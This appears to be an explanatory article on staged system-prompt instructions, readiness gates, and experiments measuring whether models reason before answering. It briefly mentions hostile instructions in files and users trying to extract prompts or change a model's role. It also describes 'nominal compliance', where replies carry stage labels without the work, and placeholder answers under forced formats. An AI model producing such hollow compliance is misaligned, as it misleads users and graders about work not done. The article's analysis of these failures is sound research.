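# Can a system prompt make a language model reason in a fixed order of stages, and how would compliance be measured?

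## What a staged instruction asks of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers who build products on these models, and many people who use them, want to influence both how a response unfolds and what it concludes. They can do this with a staged instruction, which names several stages of reasoning and the order in which the model must do them. Staged instructions often include a readiness gate, a condition that the model must meet before it may answer. A tutoring company might forbid its chatbot to help with a problem until the pupil has shown an attempt, and a programmer might forbid a coding assistant to change any file until it has written a plan. Some authors publish such instructions as general protocols and claim that these protocols make a model pause.

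Whether models follow these staged instructions and how anyone would know both depend on how a model produces text and on what exactly "in order" means.

### Next-token generation and the system prompt

The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token at random in proportion to these numbers, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

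P(reply | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × P(w₃ | prompt, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the reply's first token, w₂ its second, and so on. Every factor includes the prompt, and every factor after the first also includes the reply's earlier tokens.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or user places before the conversation and that apply to every reply. It can be long. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, by Jurafsky and Martin's count. The software puts the system prompt in front of the user's text and feeds both to the model as a single string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chats in general use special marker tokens to show who each part came from, and that the model continues the sequence. The system prompt does not change the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

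Language models follow instructions because their makers train them on many examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. They also train models to rank instructions by source. In its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) puts its own rules above those of developers, and developers' above those of users. It also concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so a model trained to follow this ranking may still fail to do so.

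Chain-of-thought prompting is a precursor of staged instructions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a way to get a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. An ordinary prompt of the time showed the model a few questions with their answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues added a line of reasoning between each question and its answer, and the model then imitated the pattern on a new question. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reproduces a sample in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans, and the worked reasoning opens with "Roger started with 5 balls". Such examples don't name stages or forbid anything, whereas a staged instruction gives explicit orders that a model can fail to follow.

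### A running example

Here is a short system prompt with five stages and a gate:

> In your reply, go through these five stages in order, each under its own label.
>
> 1. Restate: put the question in your own words.
> 2. Missing: list anything relevant that the user has not told you.
> 3. Work: reason the problem through.
> 4. Ready: say whether anything on your list could change the answer. If it could, ask for it and stop here.
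> 5. Answer: give your answer. Do not give it earlier.

Suppose a commuter writes that a monthly rail pass costs £120, that a day return costs £6, and that the journey is three days a week, and asks whether to buy the pass. A compliant reply might run:

> Restate: You want to know whether a £120 monthly pass costs less than paying £6 for each day you travel.
>
> Missing: I don't know how much time you take off or whether you use this train for anything besides work.
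>
> Work: Three days a week comes to about 13 days a month, or £78 in day returns. The pass costs as much as 20 day returns.
>
> Ready: Yes, because time off would only lower the £78, and you would need more than seven extra trips a month for the pass to be cheaper.
>
> Answer: I wouldn't buy the pass, because day returns will save you about £42 a month.

At the gate, the model checks whether each of the two unknowns on the list could change the result. If the pass had cost £84, one extra trip a month would have made the two options equal, and a compliant reply would have stopped at Ready and asked about other journeys. A reply can therefore follow this prompt without giving an answer, and a test that only counts five labels would mark it as non-compliant.

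Now three ways to fail. A premature answer is an answer, or a clear commitment to one, that appears before the model has passed the gate:

> Restate: You want to know whether the pass is worth it at three days a week, which it isn't.

The other four stages could then follow word for word as above. Every label would be in its place, but the first line would already give the verdict in a subordinate clause. The boundary between compliance and violation is not always this clear. The Work stage of the compliant reply makes no recommendation, but a strict grader might object because anyone who reads it can infer the verdict by comparing £78 with £120.

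In a reply with a skipped stage, part of the procedure is simply absent:

> Restate: You want to know whether a £120 pass is cheaper than £6 day returns.
>
> Work: Day returns three days a week cost £78 a month.
>
> Ready: Yes.
>
> Answer: The pass isn't worth buying.

Without the list of unknowns, Ready has nothing to check. (If the reply had dropped Ready instead, its answer would have been premature as well.) The last failure is nominal compliance, meaning labels in the right order without the work that they name:

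> Restate: Pass or day returns?
>
> Missing: Nothing important.
>
> Work: I weighed the costs carefully.
>
> Ready: Yes.
>
> Answer: Don't buy the pass.

All four replies give the commuter the same correct advice. Anyone who grades only the advice will find no difference between them.

### Why a prompt is not a lock

The five-stage prompt makes the model much more likely to open with "Restate" than with "Don't buy the pass". But the sampling procedure doesn't check each token against the prompt, so the model can still open with the second. Plain random sampling can produce any token, as Jurafsky and Martin note, "just with smaller chances".

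Many systems exclude the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, recent Claude models have a default "top-p" setting of 0.99, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the total probability. This cutoff depends only on probability, so if a verdict is a fairly likely way to end the Restate stage, it remains available even if the prompt forbids it.

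Small chances also add up over a long reply. Suppose the first four stages take 200 tokens and each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a premature answer. The chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one reply in five fails. These numbers are invented, and the real risk is concentrated at a few points rather than spread evenly. But because a single run can pass or fail by chance, stage-order compliance has to be a rate. It is the share of runs in which every required stage appears, in the required order, with no premature answer. Testers can't always remove the randomness, because recent Claude models reject any request that changes the temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is. And a model that always picked the most probable token could repeat the same violation every time.

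Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide for programmers who use the company's coding assistant, warns that the model will follow a written prohibition most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions. The guide says "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen.

A slip early in a reply also affects the rest of it, because the slip is in the context of every later token. Once "which it isn't" appears in the Restate line, the Work stage continues a text that already contains a verdict, and working that supports the verdict is a natural way to go on. Developers use the same effect when they "prefill" a reply by writing its opening themselves. Hugging Face gives the example of opening a reply with the first characters of a JSON record, a common data format, so that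 the model carries on in that format. Under OpenAI's ranking of sources, the model's own earlier messages have no authority, but they still shift the probabilities. Even if the model writes "on second thoughts" and reverses itself, the earlier words stay in the context.

### The reasoning trace and the reply

The model may write other text before its reply to the commuter. Developers train reasoning models to produce a reasoning trace, which is text in which the model works on the problem before it writes its reply to the user. In the format that OpenAI documents for its downloadable gpt-oss models, the trace goes into a channel called "analysis" and the reply into one called "final". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2, and the model notes that this is simple arithmetic before giving the sum in the final channel. Ronacher points out in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that traces "really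 are just text". The model generates them token by token like everything else, and a parser routes them to a separate stream.

Users often don't see that stream. Anthropic never returns the raw trace, only a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The model may skip the trace on an easy request, and may add to it between calls to outside tools.

This raises the question of whether the stages in a staged instruction belong in the trace or the reply. The running example asks for them "in the reply". Without those three words, a model might go through all five stages in its trace and send the commuter one line of advice, and an outside observer could not tell whether it had obeyed. Even with those words, the model might conclude "so, day returns" in its trace before it writes the reply's first label. A prompt writer can't simply ask for the trace, because several recent Claude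 models may refuse to put their internal reasoning into the reply. A Work stage probably has to ask for an explanation meant for the reader.

Products differ in whether they keep the reasoning trace after a reply. OpenAI tells developers who run gpt-oss to discard the trace once the reply is complete, except around tool calls, while Anthropic's recent models keep earlier traces in context by default. A verdict that appears only in the trace can therefore affect the next turn in Anthropic's recent models, but usually not in gpt-oss.

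Reasoning models have also changed the advice on prompting. OpenAI told users of its o-series, an earlier line of reasoning models, to avoid the phrase "think step by step" because the models had already been trained to do so, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. A staged instruction gives such a model a second procedure to follow in addition to the one it learned in training.

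### Where a gate can sit

The commuter prompt has the model generate all five stages in one reply. No other program steps in between stages, so only the model's probabilities keep the answer from coming too early. A developer can instead send a separate request for each stage, so that ordinary code determines when the next one begins. *OmniScientist*, an automated research system, writes up its results this way, with a new prompt for each section of the paper.

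A gate can also span turns of a conversation, so that the model must withhold something until the user has supplied something. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a developer casts the model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student and forbids it to give the full answer. Anthropic's *Best practices*, another guide to Claude Code, suggests that for larger features the user have the model interview them before anyone writes the specification. After a message ends, the model generates nothing until the user responds. But the end of the message is itself model output, so the model can ask the commuter about weekend trips and then recommend day returns in the same message, without waiting for a reply. The gate must also hold on the next turn, when the user may have lost patience and asked for the answer outright.

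The remaining place where a model may have to hold something back is before a tool call, and there it holds back an action. A tool is a program the model can run, for instance to search the web, edit a file or send an email, and OpenAI cautions that some of these actions are difficult or impossible to undo. The system prompt in *DeReAct* (2026), a paper on AI agents, sets out a cycle of Thought, Action and Observation. It allows exactly one Thought and one Action per response, and it bans giving an Action and a Final Answer together. The Observation has to come from the tool, so a model that kept writing after its Action would have to make up the result.

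A software gate is a program outside the model that withholds the next step, tool or question until the model has completed a stage. It fits conveniently between the model, which only writes a request, and the software that carries the request out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model can read files but makes no changes until the user approves a plan or switches the mode off. *OmniScientist* (2026) pairs each requirement in its stage prompts with a check that keeps the stage open if the required item is missing, so that the instruction "does not depend on the model choosing to comply".

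Software gates also have limits. Anthropic describes a script that stops Claude Code from ending its turn until a test passes, but the program overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. A gate also enforces only what its author can write as a check. Code can easily confirm that a plan exists, but a check for whether it was thought through is much harder to write. If the developer gives that judgement to a second language model, the verdict is again probabilistic.

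### Three meanings of order

In its plainest sense, "in order" means that the labels appear in sequence, with Restate before Missing, Missing before Work, and so on. A short script can check this, and the nominal reply to the commuter passes.

Order can also mean that later content depends on earlier content. In the compliant reply, Ready addresses the two unknowns listed under Missing, and the £42 in the Answer comes from the £78 in Work. One way to test for dependence is to alter an early stage and see whether the later ones change. A language model generates text from left to right, so an answer placed before the working cannot depend on it. An answer placed after the working may still ignore it, so correct label order doesn't establish dependence.

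*Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025), a paper on the use of model reasoning in human–computer interaction research, includes a checklist of similar questions for designers: whether they need orderly steps or only stages with "a degree of order between them", why they need either, and what a stage refers to when the reasoning is spread over several responses. The paper also acknowledges that the response may reflect the required process only to some degree.

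The underlying computation may not follow the order of the written stages. The commuter's sum is easy, and a network might compute "no" while it processes the question, before it writes the first token of Restate. The Work stage would then describe a result the network had already reached. A reader could not detect this from the reply, however well its stages fit together, so experiments on hidden computation look inside the network or cut the reasoning short to see what answer it has already reached.

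How much this matters depends on the prompt's purpose. The maths tutor's developer may be content with labels in order and an answer withheld, since the pupil is supposed to do the reasoning. The commuter prompt presumably puts the list of unknowns before the answer so that the list can change the answer, and correct labels alone cannot show that it does.

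## Prompt experiments on whether reasoning comes before the answer

A developer who puts a Work stage before an Answer stage expects the order to improve some answers. Researchers have tested this by asking a model the same question under different prompts, and by keeping the prompt nearly fixed while swapping the order of the reasoning and the answer. The results depend heavily on the model and the task.

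### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon post showed four AI assistants failing an easy question. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, changed the distance to 100 metres and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six system prompts. The prompt of most interest, about ten lines long, casts the model as an expert adviser on practical decisions and tells it to use STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a method that job candidates use to structure interview answers. Each stage has a short question: what the situation is, what needs to be accomplished, what action would achieve that, and what outcome the action would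 produce. The prompt sets out stages but has no readiness gate, so it doesn't forbid an early answer, although a recommendation naturally belongs under Action.

The table shows how many first replies recommended driving, in this study and in a follow-up on the newer Sonnet 4.6. The "profile" in the first study is a short description of the user that mentions the car is in the driveway.

| Model | System prompt | Replies that said to drive |
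|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Adviser role only | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and profile | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR (ten lines) | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR, profile and retrieved notes | 20 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR (ten lines) | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 60-line product prompt with STAR, first profile | 0 of 20 |
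| Sonnet 4.6 | 60-line product prompt with STAR, second profile | 6 of 20 |

On Sonnet 4.5, adding the STAR lines to the role raised the score from 0 to 17. Telling the model the car's location helped much less.

Jo credits the Task stage. In all 17 correct replies, the Task line was about the car, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and in the three failures it was about the person. Once the context contains a line about the car, "drive" is the natural continuation, so the Task line may have led to the answer, as it is supposed to under a staged instruction. But a model already likely to answer "drive" would also tend to write a Task line about the car. Rewriting the Task line and letting the model continue from there could separate the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

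The study also scored only the answers. A program searched each reply for phrases that recommend driving or walking and ignored the order of the stages. All 20 STAR replies evidently had a Task line, since Jo classified them all. It is unknown whether any of them gave its recommendation before that line, so the 85% accuracy figure is weak evidence of stage-order compliance.

### The same steps inside a product's prompt

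The question had come up during tests of InterviewMate, which coaches job candidates during live interviews. Its system prompt also contained the STAR steps, but by March 2026 they appeared alongside more than 60 lines about persona, style and the exact use of numbers. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compared this prompt with the ten-line one on Sonnet 4.6. The ten-line prompt never failed, while the long prompt failed every time with one candidate profile and 14 times out of 20 with another.

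The follow-up had no condition without STAR. Sonnet 4.6 might have answered "drive" with no system prompt, so its perfect score doesn't show how much the four steps contributed. The comparison with the long prompt doesn't have this problem, because something in those 60 lines clearly did harm.

According to Jo, the long prompt made the model answer before reasoning, because the model took style rules such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities" as an order to open with its conclusion. The evidence is a single reply in which the model begins with "Short answer: Walk", goes through the four STAR steps, notes that the user has to drive the car there, and ends by recommending driving. The reasoning came too late to affect the opening line, and a user who watches the text appear sees the wrong advice first.

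That reply is a good example of a premature answer, but it came from a manual test outside the scored runs. The test used a different profile, which repeated the ten-line prompt in its custom instructions, and the reply gives the distance as 50 metres. The reply therefore shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it caused the 34 failures in the scored runs.

Jo also counted the replies in the scored runs that mentioned that the car must be at the car wash, which gives a partial check. If the model had usually reasoned correctly but too late, many of the failed replies should have mentioned this fact. None of the first profile's failed replies did. Seven of the second profile's replies mentioned it, but two of those recommended driving, so at most five of that profile's 14 failures could match the "Short answer: Walk" pattern. In the other failures, the model either skipped the stages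 or went through them without noticing the problem. An early "walk" might still have biased the reasoning that followed, but nobody can tell from these counts.

The wording of the prompt leaves room for other explanations. "Lead with specifics, not generalities" most naturally means giving concrete detail, and a reply could obey it by opening with the car's location. Jo also cites a directive to put the "Point first", but the full prompt in the appendix doesn't contain one. The poor result could also have come from the prompt's target of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little space for four stages, or from the instruction to speak as a candidate in a job interview. The "Lead with specifics" rule was present under both profiles, so it can't account for the difference between 0 and 6.

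An obvious test would be to rerun the 60-line prompt without that rule. Jo didn't try this or any prompt of intermediate length, but lists intermediate lengths and different positions for the STAR block as future work. The raw replies are public, so a reader could also count how often the recommendation comes before the Task line. Both studies use one question and one family of models. The follow-up ran with the model's thinking mode off because setting the temperature disables it.

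### Another model and other questions

In a third study, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested five of the original system prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and STAR no longer helped. With no system prompt, the model wrongly recommended walking in 85% of sampled replies. With the ten-line STAR prompt, it did so in all of them, whether or not it wrote a reasoning trace first. Jo suggests that the Action slot forces an early commitment. But Action also came third, after Situation and Task, in the Claude experiment, where STAR produced a large improvement. The rise from 85% to 100% is only three replies in 20 and may be noise, but STAR's failure to help is much harder to dismiss.

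The third study is also more careful about scoring. Jo replaced a pattern-matching scorer with an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies, after the scorer disagreed with human labels on 62.5% of 32 fresh cases. A second measure was meant to detect answers that came before the reasoning, and was the only attempt in these three studies to score order directly. It reached only 82.8% in validation, so Jo dropped it from all claims.

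Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model can correctly answer "drive" either because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash or because it tends to give the cautious answer whatever the question. To tell these apart, they ask about cases without that constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. They tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ in one fact. When the constraint was absent, the models chose the cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials, against about 10% for human raters. Jo's studies don't include a case without the constraint, so part of the gain from STAR could be a general shift towards "drive".

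Li and colleagues also tried three prompts that resemble early stages. One asked the model to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, much like the Missing stage in the commuter prompt. Another asked it to break the goal into steps or resources, and the third asked for step-by-step thinking. Of the 12 comparisons across four models, only one showed a reliable improvement in telling the paired scenarios apart, and it was a small improvement on a model that was already good at the task. However, the benchmark's format puts the answer on the first line of the reply. If the modified prompts kept that format, a model that followed it could list the conditions only in a hidden trace or after answering, and the result would be weak evidence against stages that come before the answer.

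### Answer fields and reasoning fields

Structured output allows a more direct test of order. Developers often need a model to reply with a JSON record of named fields, and they can put a "reason" field before or after an "answer" field. If the answer field comes first, the model writes the answer before the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the answer.

The best-known example is an accidental finding in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared plain text with several ways of imposing a format, on models that are now old. On a task that involved joining the last letters of a list of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7 in plain text and 1.78 in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. The prompts had asked for reasoning first, but every JSON-mode reply put the answer before the reason, so the model was answering without working through the problem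 first.

This is strong evidence that models can fail to keep the order, but a poor measure of how the order affects accuracy, because JSON mode changed other things too. Other results from Tam and colleagues suggest JSON itself wasn't the main problem. On the same letters task, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 77.0 when instructions asked for JSON, 65.4 in plain text, and 0.67 in JSON mode. GPT-4o mini scored 86.1 with an enforced schema, which is a fixed list of fields, and 83.1 in plain text. JSON mode also did well on classification, where a model may need little written reasoning.

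In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the paper's broader claim that strict formats damage reasoning. Kurt was writing on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-generation software. According to the blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Kurt attributed most of the losses on Llama 3 8B to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the misuse of a language model to extract answers. The post accepts those criticisms but still concludes that structured output can hurt performance.

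*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) theoretically analyzes constrained decoding, in which a program blocks every token that would break a required grammar. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to compute the answer in a single step. In one step, a network with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers what circuits of fixed depth can compute with gates that count their active inputs. Deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another is outside that class if, as most theorists believe, TC⁰ is strictly smaller than a class called NL. If the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, a suitable model can carry out a long computation one token at a time.

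The theorem is about what is possible as problems grow, so it gives no reason to expect a model to have trouble with the commuter's rail fares, which it can probably work out in one step. The theorem also covers only grammars with a finite set of answers.

CRANE lets the model reason freely and switches the grammar on when the model writes an opening delimiter. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on word problems with variables in place of numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% right when the grammar applied from the start, 29% when it reasoned with no grammar, and 38% with CRANE. Only 82% of the expressions it produced with no grammar were valid. The gain was smaller on a 14-billion-parameter coding model, where all the baselines scored 42% and CRANE scored 45%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar switch at a trigger token.

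These experiments mostly compare answers given after reasoning with answers given alone. A cleaner comparison is to request both parts every time and change only their order. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) does this with two prompts, one with a "Reasoning:" heading before "Answer:" and one with the headings swapped.

Putting the answer before the reasoning can improve accuracy. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports this for a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on a task that involves choosing among statements. Moving the answer ahead of the justification changed 39 of 500 predictions, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. Written reasoning therefore influenced the answers here too, but mostly for the worse. The paper suggests that when the model discusses a wrong option, the discussion can pull it towards that option.

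Replies that put the reasoning first are also harder to score, and a careless comparison could count missing answers as bad reasoning. In a port of the same task to another model, 3.2% of the reason-first outputs ended before giving an answer, though excluding them barely narrowed the gap. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) also found more parsing problems when the rationale came first, which fine-tuning (further training on examples) largely removed.

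The most controlled experiment uses diffusion language models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order, so they can settle the last line of a reply before the lines above it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) always placed the reasoning above the answer, but barred the model from filling the answer slot until step 140. As a control, it held back one reasoning token for the same period. The paper's subtitle, *When Commitment Order Costs Accuracy in Diffusion Language Models*, indicates its overall finding that the order in which a model settles its text can reduce accuracy. A reader would have seen reasoning followed by an answer whichever the model settled first, so the written order alone would have been misleading. Ordinary left-to-right models can't fill in text this way, though they may still settle on an answer internally before they write it.

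### When the reasoning field already comes first

For at least some models, structured output reduces accuracy even when the reasoning field comes before the answer, so answer-first order does not explain all of the loss. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using schemas that place reasoning first. For the six open-weight models (those with downloadable weights), they compared structured with free-form replies in 144 combinations of model, task, format and enforcement. Structured replies were significantly less accurate in 72 combinations and significantly more accurate in four. Three newer closed models showed little or no loss when the format was requested but not enforced.

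Researchers disagree about what causes this loss. Lee and colleagues found that requesting a format caused most of it and that blocking invalid tokens added little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite on three models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. The effect seems to depend more on the model than on structured output itself.

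Enforcement can also produce compliance in name only. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to follow an XML grammar, its maths accuracy dropped by 59 points. The replies had all the fields in the right order, but they had become much shorter and left out the calculation. Some had a placeholder in the answer field, such as a promise to proceed with the algebra.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the accuracy a model loses to a structured format depends on how much spare capacity it has. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with a simple step-by-step prompt and 88.7% with a long JSON schema that asked for an understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, worked steps and an answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss on Haiku 4.5, possibly because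 their simpler schemas left it enough tokens. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when it had enough tokens to finish.

Fan's control condition is more relevant to staged instructions than the JSON condition. The models had to give the same parts of the analysis in ordinary prose, much as in the commuter prompt. Compared with plain step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet scored 0.3 points lower, Haiku 8 and GPT-4o mini 8.6. Longer instructions about how to reason can apparently make a weaker model reason worse. When the models reasoned freely before filling in the JSON, Haiku and GPT-4o mini regained about 80% and 87% of the points they had lost with the schema.

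Fan also forced GPT-4o mini to submit its solution through a tool call. The model wrote almost no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% when it could reason freely. A developer who requires a tool call as the first output may unintentionally prevent the model from reasoning first.

### Answer-first replies after a reasoning trace

Most of these losses occurred in models that did not write a reasoning trace before the reply. When a model does write one, even an answer at the top of the reply comes after reasoning, so the order of the visible parts would probably matter much less.

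The closest measurement supports this. On the three reasoning benchmarks of Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without a reasoning trace scored 5, 8 and 11 points lower when it had to use a structured format. With a trace, it scored one or two points higher in the structured format than in free-form replies. The trace's length depended mainly on the question and hardly changed with the format, so the model apparently reasoned as usual before filling in the required fields. The experiment shows that a trace protects against the loss caused by a structured format, but it did not directly test answer-first replies, because the required fields still put the reasoning first.

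Li and colleagues required the answer on the first line and left each model on its default reasoning settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro still chose the right action in 99% of the scenarios where the constraint applied, and it distinguished the paired scenarios about as well as the human raters. They had no reason-first version for comparison, so the effect of putting the answer first remains unknown.

None of these experiments gives the same model the same questions with the trace on and off, and with the answer first and last. That four-way comparison would show whether the order matters for a given model. I would guess that putting the answer first lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all, when the trace has reached a sound answer, but a trace can be absent or poor. Some models skip it when a request looks easy, and the car wash question looks very easy. On Qwen3-8B, Jo found that a trace rescued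 only about 5% of replies. In one STAR run, the model briefly considered in its trace whether the car was already near the car wash, moved on, and then recommended walking in the reply's Action line.

Testers also have to set the output cap high enough for the trace to finish. Jo first capped the output at 1,024 tokens, and the trace seemed to reduce wrong answers to between 45% and 95%, depending on the prompt. Of 35 replies with no recommendation, 31 had been cut off mid-trace. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the range was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a similar false result on Qwen, an accuracy of 0.272 caused by truncated thinking.

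## Crowded prompts, conflicting instructions and long conversations

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Jo's four STAR steps worked in a ten-line prompt but mostly failed in a product prompt with 60 lines of other rules. In a real product, a staged instruction nearly always appears alongside many other rules. Users also send requests that contradict it, and it still has to work on the twentieth message. Researchers have measured how well models follow instructions in each of these conditions, but mostly with simple constraints, such as a required word or a maximum length, because a short program can check them. Only a few results concern order.

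### Many instructions at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. The lists ranged from 10 to 500 words, with each word given as a separate instruction, and a program counted how many appeared in the report. With 500 words, even the best models included only 68% of them.

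Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three shapes of decline. Some models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy at a steady rate. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest losses first. These labels depend partly on how one fits the curve. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) fits curves to the same published outputs and classes Gemini 2.5 Pro as linear.

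These scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test on 2026 models. They included every word from a list of 500, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. At these lengths, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on its reasoning trace, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the request was impractical. These failures did not look like forgetting. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, concludes that long instruction files are now viable, but concedes that including a word is only one kind of instruction.

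Other kinds are much harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts that each contained between one and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. A program checked every constraint. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but with seven constraints it satisfied all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

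The same model can do so well on one test and so poorly on the other partly because of the scoring. Arize reports the share of instructions that a model followed, while Vasileva's figure counts a reply only if it followed every instruction. Stage-order compliance is also all-or-nothing. Suppose the commuter prompt makes six demands, five stages in their places and no early answer, and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it meets all six only 74% of the time, since 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74. Vasileva found that failures were in fact nearly independent. Averaged over models, the pass rate for a single constraint fell gently as the number of constraints, k, rose:

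pass rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

At k = 8 this is about 41%, but models satisfied all eight constraints only 5.7% of the time. (Eight independent tries at 41% would succeed together less than 0.1% of the time. The average hides strong models and easy combinations, which probably supply most of the successes.)

Compliance also depends on the type of constraint. Models included a required word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 80% of the time across all prompts. For alphabetical order, the rate fell from 91% alone to 44% across all prompts. Pass rates fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure and order as for constraints on vocabulary. "Order" here means patterns such as sentences of increasing length, so the result doesn't carry over directly to stages of reasoning. A stage label is in some ways just a required word. The readiness gate is a prohibition, and Vasileva's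 models obeyed a ban on a given word 90% of the time overall. But a model can obey that ban by never using the word, whereas it must eventually give the commuter's verdict, and the gate restricts only when.

Vasileva also told three models to plan before they wrote. Two did so every time, and the third did 56% of the time. Some models can evidently follow a two-step order easily when no other instruction has to come first. Planning did not raise the number of constraints the models could handle, and the strongest model did slightly worse with it.

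Prompts written for real agents are even harder to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. The best model it tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions, as Kutomanov (2026) notes in the review *Instruction Capacity*. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such tasks into parts with shorter instructions, which is similar to sending a separate request for each stage.

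### When the user asks for something else

The commuter might write, "Just tell me yes or no," when the system prompt requires five stages, and no reply can satisfy both. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, built 1,200 direct conflicts of this sort from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five, or English against French. They put one constraint in the system message and its opposite in the user's message, then swapped the two, so that a model's general tendency to write in English, for example, would not count as obedience.

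The six models, all from 2024 or earlier, followed these constraints between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time when only one was present. When the user contradicted the system message, they followed the system message far less often, with averages from 9.6% for Qwen to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Larger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4o averaged 40.8%, below GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o from 47.0% to 63.8% on the simple prompts but barely affected Qwen. With the plain system message, only 0.1% to 20.3% of replies acknowledged the conflict, depending on the model.

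*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a milder effect. It adapted 500 system messages from real usage logs and paired each with a five-turn conversation. About a fifth of the user turns contradicted the system message. GPT-4o met every relevant system constraint on 71.4% of those turns, against 77.8% of the turns without a conflict. GPT-4-Turbo showed no difference, and Qwen2-72B dropped from 67.4% to 52.6%. The conflicts in SysBench are less symmetrical than those in Control Illusion, because many involve a user asking the model to leave its role or reveal something, and models get a lot of training in declining such requests, which is the correct response. A demand for a quick answer is probably closer to the formatting conflicts in Control Illusion, because the user is asking for a normal service in a different form.

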